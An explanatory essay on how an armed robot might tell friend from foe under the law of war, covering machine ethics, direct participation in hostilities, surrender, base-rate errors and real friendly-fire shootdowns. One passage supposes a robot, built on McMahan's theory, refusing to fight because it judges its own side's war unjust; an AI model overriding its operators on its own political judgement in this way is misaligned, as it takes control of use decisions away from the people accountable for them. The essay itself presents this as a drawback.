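# How a Robot Should Tell Friend from Foe, and Whether Human Life Should Come First

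## What a machine needs before it can decide whom to harm or protect

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its work ranges from essays about what a machine ought to do to prototypes with moral rules in their code. Its hardest case is a machine that can kill or protect people, because a mistaken shot can be irreversible and holding fire can also lead to a death.

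Suppose an armed sentry robot stands at the gate of a fuel depot in a country at war. It is night. Someone is walking up the road towards the gate, carrying something long, and has not stopped. A few metres behind the robot stands a human guard, who will probably be the first to die if the walker is an attacker. Before the robot shoots, or doesn't, its software has to get through five jobs:

1. It perceives. Cameras and microphones turn light, heat and sound into data, and somewhere in the data is a moving shape the size of a person.
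2. It classifies. The shape is a person and not a deer, the long thing is a rifle or a shovel, and the person is an enemy soldier, a farmer, or the depot's own cook coming back late.
3. It checks what is permitted. Given that label, may the robot use force at all, and how much?
4. It chooses. Several things may be permissible at once: calling out, waking the guard, waiting, firing a warning shot, shooting to kill.
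5. It acts, and it has to keep looking while it acts, because the walker may drop the rifle a second before the shot.

The classifier and the rules can fail separately. Even excellent rules will allow the robot to kill a cook if the classifier mistakes him for an enemy soldier. And even with a correct classification, the robot will kill a man with his hands up if its rules leave out surrender.

Identifying what a person is carrying and deciding whether to shoot also differ in how they can be tested. A tester can check whether the object is a rifle or a shovel, but it is harder to establish whether the robot was right to shoot. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attempts to build machines that make moral decisions, illustrates the difference with a picture of a giraffe. Facts settle whether the picture shows a giraffe, but philosophers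 still dispute whether there are any objective, universal moral values, so anyone testing a moral machine has to choose a standard first. Some writers in the field conclude that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right action. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that doing nothing is also a choice with moral weight.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. The weakest is the *ethical impact agent*, whose actions do good or harm whether or not anyone meant them to. His example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has some safety or security concern built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the available funds before it pays out. An *explicit ethical agent* works with ethical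 information directly, applying general principles to varied situations and working out what to do when the principles conflict. Moor had to use a fictional example for this kind, Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who cannot kill a human even under orders. A *full ethical agent* can make ethical judgements and often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

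The depot robot could be any of these except the last. If its gun fires at whatever moves, it is only an impact agent. A metal stop bolted to the turret, so that the barrel cannot swing towards the guard's post, would make it an implicit ethical agent. Adding an ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and can block it, would move the robot some way towards being an explicit ethical agent. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree.

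Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were not enough. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a later popular version, he gave armed drones and "battle bots" operating around civilians as one reason nobody could avoid the subject. In 2007 he still called explicit ethical robots futuristic. By 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues could collect 49 papers on 48 systems that explicitly take ethical variables into account. They counted sufficiently detailed designs as well as finished systems, so the figure measures research activity more than robots in use.

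Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor's scheme never defines a moral agent, and that it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. They quote a stricter definition by the philosopher Himma, on which a moral agent must choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules. Himma adds that it must be conscious, and Tolmeijer and colleagues saw no sign of consciousness in the systems of their day. Moor answers this kind of objection with the example of a chess program, which plays well without consciousness or free will because it gets the information it needs and processes it well. For the sentry, that seems right as far as it goes, because the cook needs the robot to hold fire whether or not it is aware of doing so.

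The objection Moor took most seriously was that machines lack common sense. A human guard knows without written instructions that people still carry shovels in wartime, come home late, and walk oddly when drunk. Language models (AI systems trained on text, which in some robots also plan actions) have acquired a good deal of this knowledge since Moor wrote, so the objection is somewhat weaker now. Only testing could show whether they have enough common sense to guard a gate at night.

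### Rules that people write and behaviour that machines learn

People can write the rules for the permission check, the machine can learn it from examples, or designers can combine both methods. Tolmeijer and colleagues call these top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, following a scheme by Allen, Smit and Wallach.

Written rules make a robot's behaviour predictable, but people must already know the right answers and state them precisely enough for a computer. Exceptions make this difficult. "Do not shoot civilians" needs a clause for civilians who are themselves shooting, that clause needs a definition of taking part in the fighting, and the rule grows with every case that someone remembers. Rules can also conflict. When the walker is ten metres away, one rule forbids firing at a person whom the robot has not identified, and another requires it to protect the guard. A programmer can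 rank the rules beforehand, but it is often hard to say which should come first, and the ranking only covers the rules that somebody thought of.

To learn its behaviour, a robot needs many consistently labelled examples, described in terms it can process. It may be able to learn what surrender looks like from thousands of pictures, without anyone having to define it. But it may also learn the wrong lesson, or fail to apply the right one to cases unlike its examples. If every surrendering soldier in the training pictures stands upright with both arms in the air, the robot may not recognise that a soldier with a shattered shoulder is surrendering. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) questions whether a machine that has inferred its values from data can make decisions in line with human moral reasoning at all.

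Moor would have treated that as an empirical question. He proposed comparing a robot's decisions with human judgements, or asking the robot to justify its decisions, and he expected the justifications to be the more convincing evidence. That preference is harder to defend now, because a language model can produce a fluent justification whether or not it describes what led to the action. A tester would want to see the decisions as well.

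The obvious design for the sentry is a learned classifier whose labels feed a set of written rules. The classifier recognises rifles, which is very hard to put into rules, and the rules cover things that are easy to write down, such as the ban on shooting prisoners. But the rules can use only the label, so even a perfectly written ban on shooting people who surrender won't protect a surrendering man whom the classifier has marked "armed, advancing".

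The most famous written rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he introduced in a 1942 short story. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they would break the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two laws. Asimov wrote the laws as a story device, not an engineering specification. Moor liked the idea of a robot that reasons from principles but judged the laws inadequate as an ethics for real machines.

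### The terms of the law of war

In wartime, the designer of a permission check can start from international humanitarian law, or the law of war, without first settling moral philosophy. That law already defines in fairly exact terms whom a party may attack.

A *combatant* is a member of a party's armed forces. The enemy may attack combatants even when they are not shooting at anyone. A *civilian* is anyone who is not a combatant, leaving aside military medics and chaplains, whom the law protects separately. Attacking civilians is unlawful except while they take a direct part in hostilities. When in doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian. The rule doesn't set a percentage for doubt, so whoever programs the sentry would have to choose one.

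*Hors de combat* is French for "out of the fight". It covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly show they mean to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. Nobody may attack them. The ban also protects people whom the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so a robot's poor camera may not excuse an attack on them.

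Three duties govern the attack itself. *Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm to enemy soldiers does not count in this comparison. *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

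The sentry's classification can therefore go out of date quickly. A civilian can become a lawful target and then stop being one within minutes, and a wounded combatant stops being one at once. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and is back in civilian use by the time of the strike. The ICRC is more pessimistic about autonomous weapons aimed at people, and finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which they would not bring a significant risk of violations, against wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Outside war, it points to the stricter rules of human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

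An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on the weapon's shape or software. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its operator, and some autonomous weapons use no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. Governments have argued for years about how to word the definition in a UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

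As the group finished its work in September 2026, the chair explained for the record how to read the final version. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it to do. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the people behind the attack, such as one formation, from a category within which the system chooses the targets. An order to the depot robot to shoot any armed person who passes the fence names a category, so the robot fits the description.

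That description is not yet legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the treaty's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding one. Meanwhile, the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, though not every state has accepted the same treaties. Türkiye reminded the expert group that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which sets out many of the rules above.

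### Two meanings of "humans take precedence"

People who want robots to put humans first can mean a claim about value or a claim about authority.

The claim about value can be stated as a *human priority rule*, which places human life above property, animals and machines whenever they conflict. Under this rule, the sentry should let the depot and itself be destroyed rather than kill the cook. The rule doesn't settle the choice between the guard and the walker, because both are human.

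The claim about authority is that human decisions outrank the machine's. For weapons, this means *human control*, the requirement that people keep enough judgement and power over a weapon to answer for its use. The UN expert group affirmed in its final report that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Türkiye stated that it did not read the text as demanding constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, it might be enough that an officer set the sentry's limits a week earlier, even if no one approves the individual shot.

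Moor recognized that being able to make a decision does not give a robot the authority to make it. Even if a robot could competently choose a woman's next meal, she could justifiably want to choose it herself. But he also judged the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina incompetent, and thought a robot might one day distribute aid more fairly. In such a case, putting human life first could be a reason to let the machine decide.

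Asimov's laws contain both claims and rank the ban on harming people above the duty to obey them. The ranking matters at the depot gate if the walker drops the rifle and raises both hands, but the badly frightened guard gives the robot an unlawful order to fire. A robot that always puts human decisions first will shoot, while one that puts human life first will refuse and so overrule the only human in charge.

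## Friend, foe and lawful target are different things

When people ask whether a robot can tell friend from foe, they usually want to know whether it will shoot the right people. Knowing which side somebody is on doesn't settle that. Before the guard at the depot could say that killing the walker was right, he would need answers to four questions:

1. Whose side is the walker on?
2. What is the walker's legal status: combatant, civilian, or someone with special protection, such as a medic?
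3. What is the walker doing at this moment?
4. Is the walker morally liable to be killed? People are liable in this sense if killing them would not wrong them, because of something they have done.

The word "foe" describes only which side someone is on. A retired schoolteacher who hopes the robot's army will lose is a foe, and so is a prisoner in a locked hut, but nobody may shoot either of them. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on their status and conduct at that moment. Even then, a soldier can shoot a lawful target and still do something that he and everyone in his unit would consider a serious moral wrong.

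### What a radio reply can establish

Air forces have used machines to tell friend from foe since the Second World War. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an interrogator, usually mounted with a radar, sends a coded radio challenge to an aircraft or vehicle. A transponder on board replies with an answer computed from a secret key that the crew loaded beforehand. The interrogator checks the answer with the same key to recognise a friendly reply. Modern military versions vary the challenge and the expected answer so that an enemy cannot record one reply and play it back later.

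A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, because hardly anyone else could have produced it. It isn't proof, since an enemy may have captured a set with the key still loaded.

An operator learns much less from silence. A friendly aircraft stays silent if its transponder has failed, if the crew has switched it off or loaded yesterday's key, or if a hill blocks the signal. An enemy aircraft stays silent because its crew doesn't have the key. An airliner answers the open civil codes, which anyone can imitate, but not the secret military challenge. Nobody can build a challenge that only enemies will answer, since enemies have no reason to cooperate. IFF can therefore sort aircraft into "friend" and "unknown", but it can't identify a foe, despite its name. To classify an unknown aircraft as an enemy, an air defence crew needs other evidence, such as the aircraft's course, where it took off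 and what kind of radar it is using.

Suppose the depot's staff wear radio tags that answer the robot's challenge. In one month, to use invented numbers, 100 people walk up to the gate at night: 80 staff, 18 villagers and two attackers. One tag in twenty has a flat battery or has been left in a drawer, so four of the staff don't answer. The villagers and attackers don't answer either, which makes 24 silent people. If the robot treats silence as hostile, 22 of the 24 people it shoots will be staff or villagers. Better tags would save the four staff, but 18 of the remaining 20 silent people would still be villagers.

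Engineers designed IFF to keep forces from shooting at their own side, not to identify civilians. It sometimes fails even to prevent friendly fire.

### Whom the law allows a party to attack

A person can become a lawful target by belonging to a fighting force or by what they do. The treaties mention civilians who take a "direct part in hostilities" but don't define the phrase. After several years of meetings with experts, the ICRC published its interpretation in 2009, the *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. It is detailed enough to show what a machine would have to find out, though it isn't binding law and the experts disagreed about several parts of it.

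Domestic law settles who belongs to a country's regular forces, and uniforms and insignia usually show it. Apart from medics and chaplains, a member's job makes no difference, and membership lasts until he leaves active duty.

Rebel groups and militias have no such formal rolls. The ICRC counts someone as a member of an organised armed group only if that person has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. It rejects looser signs such as family ties and general affiliation, because attackers could easily get them wrong or abuse them. Under this test, the group's fundraisers, propagandists and weapons smugglers remain civilians, although a court may well imprison them. Unless a uniform or distinctive weapon reveals a person's combat function, a camera at a gate can't detect it, and someone has to know the person's history.

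Everyone else is a civilian, and loses protection only through specific acts. The ICRC requires an act to meet all three of these criteria before it counts as direct participation:

1. *Threshold of harm.* The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The harm need not actually happen. Clearing the enemy's mines is enough, and so is tapping the phones of its high command. Refusing to work as a lookout is not.
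2. *Direct causation.* The act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
3. *Belligerent nexus.* The purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

The requirement of direct causation protects most of the population from being lawful targets. In a modern war nearly everyone contributes something, and without this limit a baker or a taxpayer could be a target. Whether a contribution is direct doesn't depend on whether it was indispensable. An army can't fight without food and ammunition, but the people who cook the food or work in the ammunition factory don't take a direct part, because they only maintain the army's capacity to do harm. One of several lookouts at an ambush does take a direct part, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him.

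Whether a civilian driver is a lawful target can depend on where the truck is going. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun crew at the front is almost certainly participating directly in hostilities, but one who drives the same load from a factory to a port is not. The truck could look identical in aerial images of the two journeys. It is a military objective on both, but if it is going to the port, the attacker has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment.

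The nexus criterion excludes much violence that looks like fighting. Bank robbers who shoot at the police during a war are not taking part in hostilities. Refugees can block a road and hold up an armoured column without taking part, but civilians who block it so that insurgents can escape are taking part. A farmer who shoots at soldiers trying to murder him is not. The ICRC points out that otherwise an unlawful attack would become lawful as soon as the victim fought back. The nexus depends on an act's objective purpose, because the experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably read a civilian's private motives in a split second. Even so, a robot would have to know who started the shooting at the farm, and why.

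A civilian who takes part in the fighting loses protection only for as long as the act lasts. The act can begin with preparation for a specific attack and include the journey there and back. It ends when he has separated from the operation, for example by hiding the weapon and going back to other work. If he fights again next week, he loses protection again. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", and some soldiers hate it. The ICRC defends it, arguing that past participation doesn't reliably predict what a civilian will do next. Members of organised armed groups don't regain protection between attacks, because regaining it would encourage groups to operate as "farmers by day and fighters by night".

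Not every army works from this guidance. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) contrasts its approach to direct participation with that of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. Two allied robots on the same road could therefore need different permission checks, each consistent with its own government's reading of the law.

The presumption in favour of civilians also applies when there is doubt about whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities or whether someone belongs to an armed group. Treating a silent transponder as hostile reverses this presumption. The required certainty is lower than in a criminal trial and varies with the circumstances, which the ICRC says include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake in either direction would cause. A single confidence threshold is therefore a poor way to implement the rule. If the sentry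 is alone, waiting ten more seconds may risk only the loss of a machine, so it should need better evidence than a soldier under fire. If the guard is standing behind it, the delay could get him killed. Even when the presumption applies, the law still allows force against a dangerous civilian under the stricter standards of law enforcement and self-defence.

### Whether soldiers may kill each other

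The law lets soldiers on both sides attack each other and does not ask who started the war. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, gave the standard moral defence of this position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone starts with a right not to be killed, and keeps it unless they do something to lose it.
2. People lose that right by becoming dangerous to others.
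3. Soldiers on both sides of a war are dangerous to each other.
4. Political leaders are responsible for starting the war. Soldiers fight out of loyalty or because the state makes them, and the injustice of the war is not their crime.
5. So soldiers on both sides may kill each other, whichever side is in the right.

Philosophers call the conclusion the moral equality of combatants. Jeff McMahan attacked it most fully in *Killing in War* (2009). He agrees that everyone starts with a right not to be killed, but denies that being dangerous is enough to lose it. If a guard draws a gun on a bank robber, the guard is certainly dangerous to him, and the robber still has no right to shoot. McMahan therefore argues:

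1. Everyone starts with a right not to be killed.
2. People lose that right by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, meaning a threat to someone who has done nothing to become liable to it.
3. Soldiers who defend their country against aggression do threaten the invaders. But the invaders have made themselves liable by invading, so the threat is not unjust.
4. So the defenders keep their right not to be killed, and an invader who kills one of them does wrong even if he obeys every rule of the law of war.

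The disagreement is mainly about what makes a person lose the right to life. If the answer is danger alone, the bank robber is a serious problem for Walzer. His best defence is that war differs from robbery because soldiers act collectively, under orders, and often without much choice. McMahan replies that pressure and honest mistakes can excuse soldiers from much of the blame, but do not permit them to kill people who have done no wrong. That seems right about conscripts who invade a peaceful neighbour. We can pity them without thinking the neighbour's soldiers have lost any rights.

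Seth Lazar's *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) sets out an awkward consequence of McMahan's view. If a little responsibility for an unjust war is enough to make someone liable, then many civilians who voted for it or paid for it are liable too. If it takes a lot of responsibility, many frightened or misinformed soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, and even a just war becomes very hard to fight. Any threshold will seem to misclassify some people.

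A machine built on Walzer's view would need to identify the enemy's combatants and determine which of them are out of the fight. It wouldn't need to take into account what the war was about, so both armies could use the same software with the labels for the two sides swapped.

A machine built on McMahan's view would also have to be told whether its own side's cause is just. If the cause were unjust, the machine would refuse to shoot at soldiers who were only defending their country, and for most purposes it would refuse to fight. If the cause were just, it could attack enemy soldiers, but it would have reason to spare those who bore little responsibility when it could do so safely. Few armies would want to buy such a machine. *Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009) lists a robot that refuses an otherwise legitimate order among the possible harms of military robotics, and a robot that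 refused to fight because the war was unjust would be an extreme example.

The obvious objection is that neither soldiers nor machines can judge whether a war is just. Governments keep the relevant intelligence secret, both sides hear propaganda, and most soldiers in most wars believe they are in the right. A robot would be even less able to judge, because its owner supplies its information and could set the input to "just". If both sides did this, their robots would shoot exactly as robots built on Walzer's view would.

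McMahan replies that ignorance affects how much we should blame someone, but not what is permissible. A nurse who unknowingly injects poison from a mislabelled bottle may be blameless, but the patient has not lost the right to live. Some wars are also easy enough to judge, such as an invasion to annex a country that has threatened nobody. He still thinks the law should for now treat soldiers on both sides alike, rather than punish everyone who fights on the unjust side. Otherwise each side would claim to be the just one, and soldiers who were already criminals for fighting would have less reason to spare prisoners.

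The reply succeeds against Walzer, since the limits of a soldier's knowledge can't show that killing defenders is permissible. But it doesn't help the programmer, who has to put some value into the machine and has no impartial source for it. It is sensible, and consistent with McMahan's own view of the law, to give the robot the law's symmetrical rules and ask the people who send it whether they should be fighting at all.

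Robots make one of Walzer's premises less secure. A soldier who shoots at an unaccompanied robot endangers only equipment. Walzer could answer that the soldier belongs to an army that endangers people elsewhere, but this is a weaker argument than saying that two soldiers in a firefight may each shoot to stay alive.

### Five cases

The table's moral column assumes that the person's side is fighting an unjust war. If that side's cause is just, McMahan would generally say that none of the five is liable.

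| Person | Side | Legal status | Conduct | Lawful target now? | Morally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child scouting for fighters | Enemy | Civilian | Reporting a unit's position | Probably, while she does it | Hardly, for McMahan; unclear for Walzer |
| Badly wounded soldier | Enemy | Combatant, out of the fight | Lying defenceless | No | No, on either view |
| Soldier surrendering by gesture | Enemy | Combatant, out of the fight | Raising both hands | No | No, on either view |
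| Army cook | Enemy | Combatant | Making soup | Yes | Yes for Walzer; perhaps for McMahan |
| Farmer with a rifle | Unknown | Civilian, unless evidence shows otherwise | Walking | No, unless he is on his way to fight | No, unless he is fighting |

The example of the child comes from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 Scharre, a US Army Ranger, was with a small team on an Afghan mountainside near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six came up from a village with some goats. She walked a slow loop around them and kept looking over. They later realised that the chirping they had heard was her radio. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters came. Scharre writes that the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, and that nobody considered it.

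His reading of the law is harsh but plausible. The ICRC counts passing tactical information to attacking forces as direct participation, and its experts discussed a woman who kept peeking into a building to show the enemy where troops had taken cover. It also accepts that children below the lawful recruitment age may lose protection. But the law only allows a party to attack a lawful target and doesn't require it to. The ICRC argues that force must not exceed what is actually necessary, and gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who phones targets through to an air force. If the side under attack firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the caller without extra risk. The experts disagreed about whether the law requires capture when it is possible. None of them claimed that soldiers must take greater risks to capture someone, or that they may kill where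 there is plainly no need.

The case is clearer morally than legally. McMahan's account explains why, since a girl of six bears almost no responsibility for what she is doing. Walzer's principle about danger fits less well because she was dangerous to the team, although his argument is about soldiers and she wasn't one. A robot that attacked every lawful target would have killed her. To prevent that, its designers would have to treat legality as a limit on what it may do and give it further reasons to hold fire.

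A badly wounded enemy soldier still belongs to the enemy army, but he is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), so the law forbids attacking him. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists unconsciousness and shipwreck among the conditions that can also make someone *hors de combat*. Walzer's moral view agrees with the law because the soldier is no longer dangerous. McMahan's does too, because even though the soldier may still be responsible for what he did, killing him would prevent nothing.

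It is hard to tell a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting from one who is still fighting. A man lying still behind a wall may be dying or taking aim. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, argues in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that current machines don't understand contextual signals like these the way a human does. The objection is old, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets it out before defending autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal wars.

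Surrender by gesture is even harder to recognise. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that it requires recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. The last intention matters because surrender is a *performative* act. Just as saying "I promise" in the right circumstances creates a promise, a soldier who sincerely signals surrender has thereby surrendered and changed from a legitimate target into a protected person.

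Detecting raised hands is not enough to recognise surrender. Computer vision has improved a lot since 2015, and finding the hands is probably no longer the hardest part. But the signals vary between countries and kinds of military unit, and some are false. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is *perfidy*, a war crime. If a robot spares everyone who raises their hands, enemy troops can raise them whenever it comes near and pick up their rifles once it has gone. A robot that has been tricked once also has to decide what to do when the same soldiers raise their hands again, since they may really be surrendering this time.

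Sparrow points out that a robot may be unable to take anyone prisoner, a problem human soldiers seldom face. If no human unit is nearby, people who have surrendered to the robot would eventually be entitled to rejoin the war, and their enemies might then suspect that every surrender to a robot is a trick. Additional Protocol I's conditions for protecting a surrendering soldier don't include having someone there to lead him away, so it gives little support to those who would say that nobody can surrender to a machine that can't accept it.

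Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how good a robot would have to be, and doesn't choose between them. It might have to match what human soldiers actually achieve, match what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. People who judge the rules of war by their results should accept a robot that matches actual soldiers, because any improvement on that saves lives. But some actual soldiers never bother to check. Anyone who thinks a surrendering soldier has a right to a proper check should ask for at least every reasonable effort. It is hard to see why his claim against an army should be weaker because it sent a machine.

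Engineers could try to avoid the problem by building a robot that fires only at people who are shooting at that moment. It would hardly ever hit someone who had surrendered, but Sparrow notes that it would also lose much of its military use. He also considers equipping every military unit with a "surrender beacon", but this would have the same weakness as IFF. A silent beacon doesn't prove that a soldier is still fighting, because he may have lost it.

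The law on attacking an enemy army's cook is clear, but the moral question is not. He is a member of the armed forces, so the other side may attack him even while he is cooking. A civilian contractor hired for the same job is protected, even at the front line, because feeding soldiers is only indirect participation. A man who cooks for a rebel group and does no fighting is also a civilian. All three make the same contribution to the war. Walzer can say that the uniformed cook has joined a body of people whose business is fighting, and may pick up a rifle tomorrow. On McMahan's view, the cook's uniform matters only as evidence of what he has chosen to support, and he may be no more liable than the contractor. The legal distinction has a great practical advantage for a robot because a uniform is visible, though a robot could mistake a contractor wearing one for a soldier.

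Of the people at the depot gate, the farmer with a rifle is the one a machine is most likely to misjudge. Sparrow suggests that a robot might be able to find enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule would detect any armed person, including farmers in places where they carry rifles against thieves or wolves. The ICRC accepts that certain weapons can help show that someone is a fighter, but the presumption of protection still applies when the evidence leaves doubt.

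His legal position also depends on what happened before he came into view. If he is on his way to join an ambush, the walk is already part of the attack and he is a lawful target. If he has hidden the rifle after the ambush and gone back to his field, he is protected again, unless he has a lasting combat role in an armed group. If the robot belongs to an invading army, he could also be part of a *levée en masse*, a mass rising in which inhabitants of unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms as the invader approaches. They lose civilian status if they carry their arms openly and respect the law of war.

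*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that autonomous weapons work from target profiles that people program beforehand. Each profile consists of technical indicators that the sensors and software can recognise. A profile for "person with rifle" would match the farmer equally well on his way to the ambush and the next morning, when he was out looking for a wolf.

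## How often people and machines misidentify targets

Suppose a camera is watching a town square with 1,000 people in view, 20 of whom are fighters. A classifier labels each person as a fighter or a civilian, and it is right 95% of the time about each group. It correctly flags 19 of the 20 fighters but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 28% of the 68 people flagged are fighters, so an army that shot everyone flagged would kill more than two civilians for every fighter.

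The result is this poor because civilians greatly outnumber fighters, so even a small error rate among them adds up to a lot of people. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the crowd the *base rate*. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters that the classifier flags, and *c* the share of civilians that it correctly leaves alone, then:

share of flagged people who are fighters = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

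The table keeps *s* at 95% and varies the other two.

| Accuracy on civilians | Civilians wrongly flagged | Flagged people who are fighters, if 20 in 1,000 are | The same, if 2 in 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 50 | 28% | 4% |
| 99% | about 10 | 66% | 16% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 95% | 66% |

Catching the one fighter it missed would hardly improve the first classifier, because only 20 of the 69 people it flagged, or 29%, would be fighters. Nearly all the benefit comes from mistaking fewer civilians for fighters.

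A laboratory accuracy figure can therefore mislead a buyer. If a tester shows the first classifier 500 pictures of fighters and 500 of civilians, 95% of the people it flags will be fighters. In the square, 28% of the people it flags would be fighters.

A second check can help a lot if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a guard who is also right 95% of the time checks everyone on the list, and his errors are independent of the classifier's. He will confirm about 18 fighters and two or three civilians, so 88% of the people he confirms will be fighters. But if he only looks at the same blurred picture, he will probably misidentify the shovel too.

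### Aircraft shot down by mistake

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. About seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

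The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's data recordings. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civil identification code. But one crew member had reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up. Fogarty thought the military code had probably come from a different aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his equipment set to listen there. He attributed much of the remaining error to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack fit what they see to that expectation. The airliner didn't answer the ship's warnings, but most of them went out on a military frequency that it couldn't receive.

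Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain had acted prudently on the information he was using. Fogarty was a little generous to the designers, because the ship's large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work it out during a battle by comparing altitude readings on a small screen.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a battery of American Patriot ground-based air defence missiles shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery received no friendly reply from the Tornado, and British investigators thought the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without its crew noticing. They also found that the computer's criteria covered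 anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder for anyone else to correct the mistake. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

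The next day an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as an Iraqi ballistic missile.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught crews to trust the software. The board also noted that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a period when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile. This is the same problem as in the town square, but real targets are much rarer. If a computer mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

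Operators can't solve both problems just by trusting their machines less. Less trust might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe their instruments.

On the night of 21 December 2024, USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at two friendly F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was helping to defend the carrier against drones and missiles that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had launched across the Red Sea. One missile brought down the first jet after its two crew members had ejected. Another passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

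TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy investigators found the ship's identification friend or foe system had been failing on and off, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions had also been dropping out. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly". The crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

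So the sailors drew a conclusion from a missing reply when their own equipment was at fault. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

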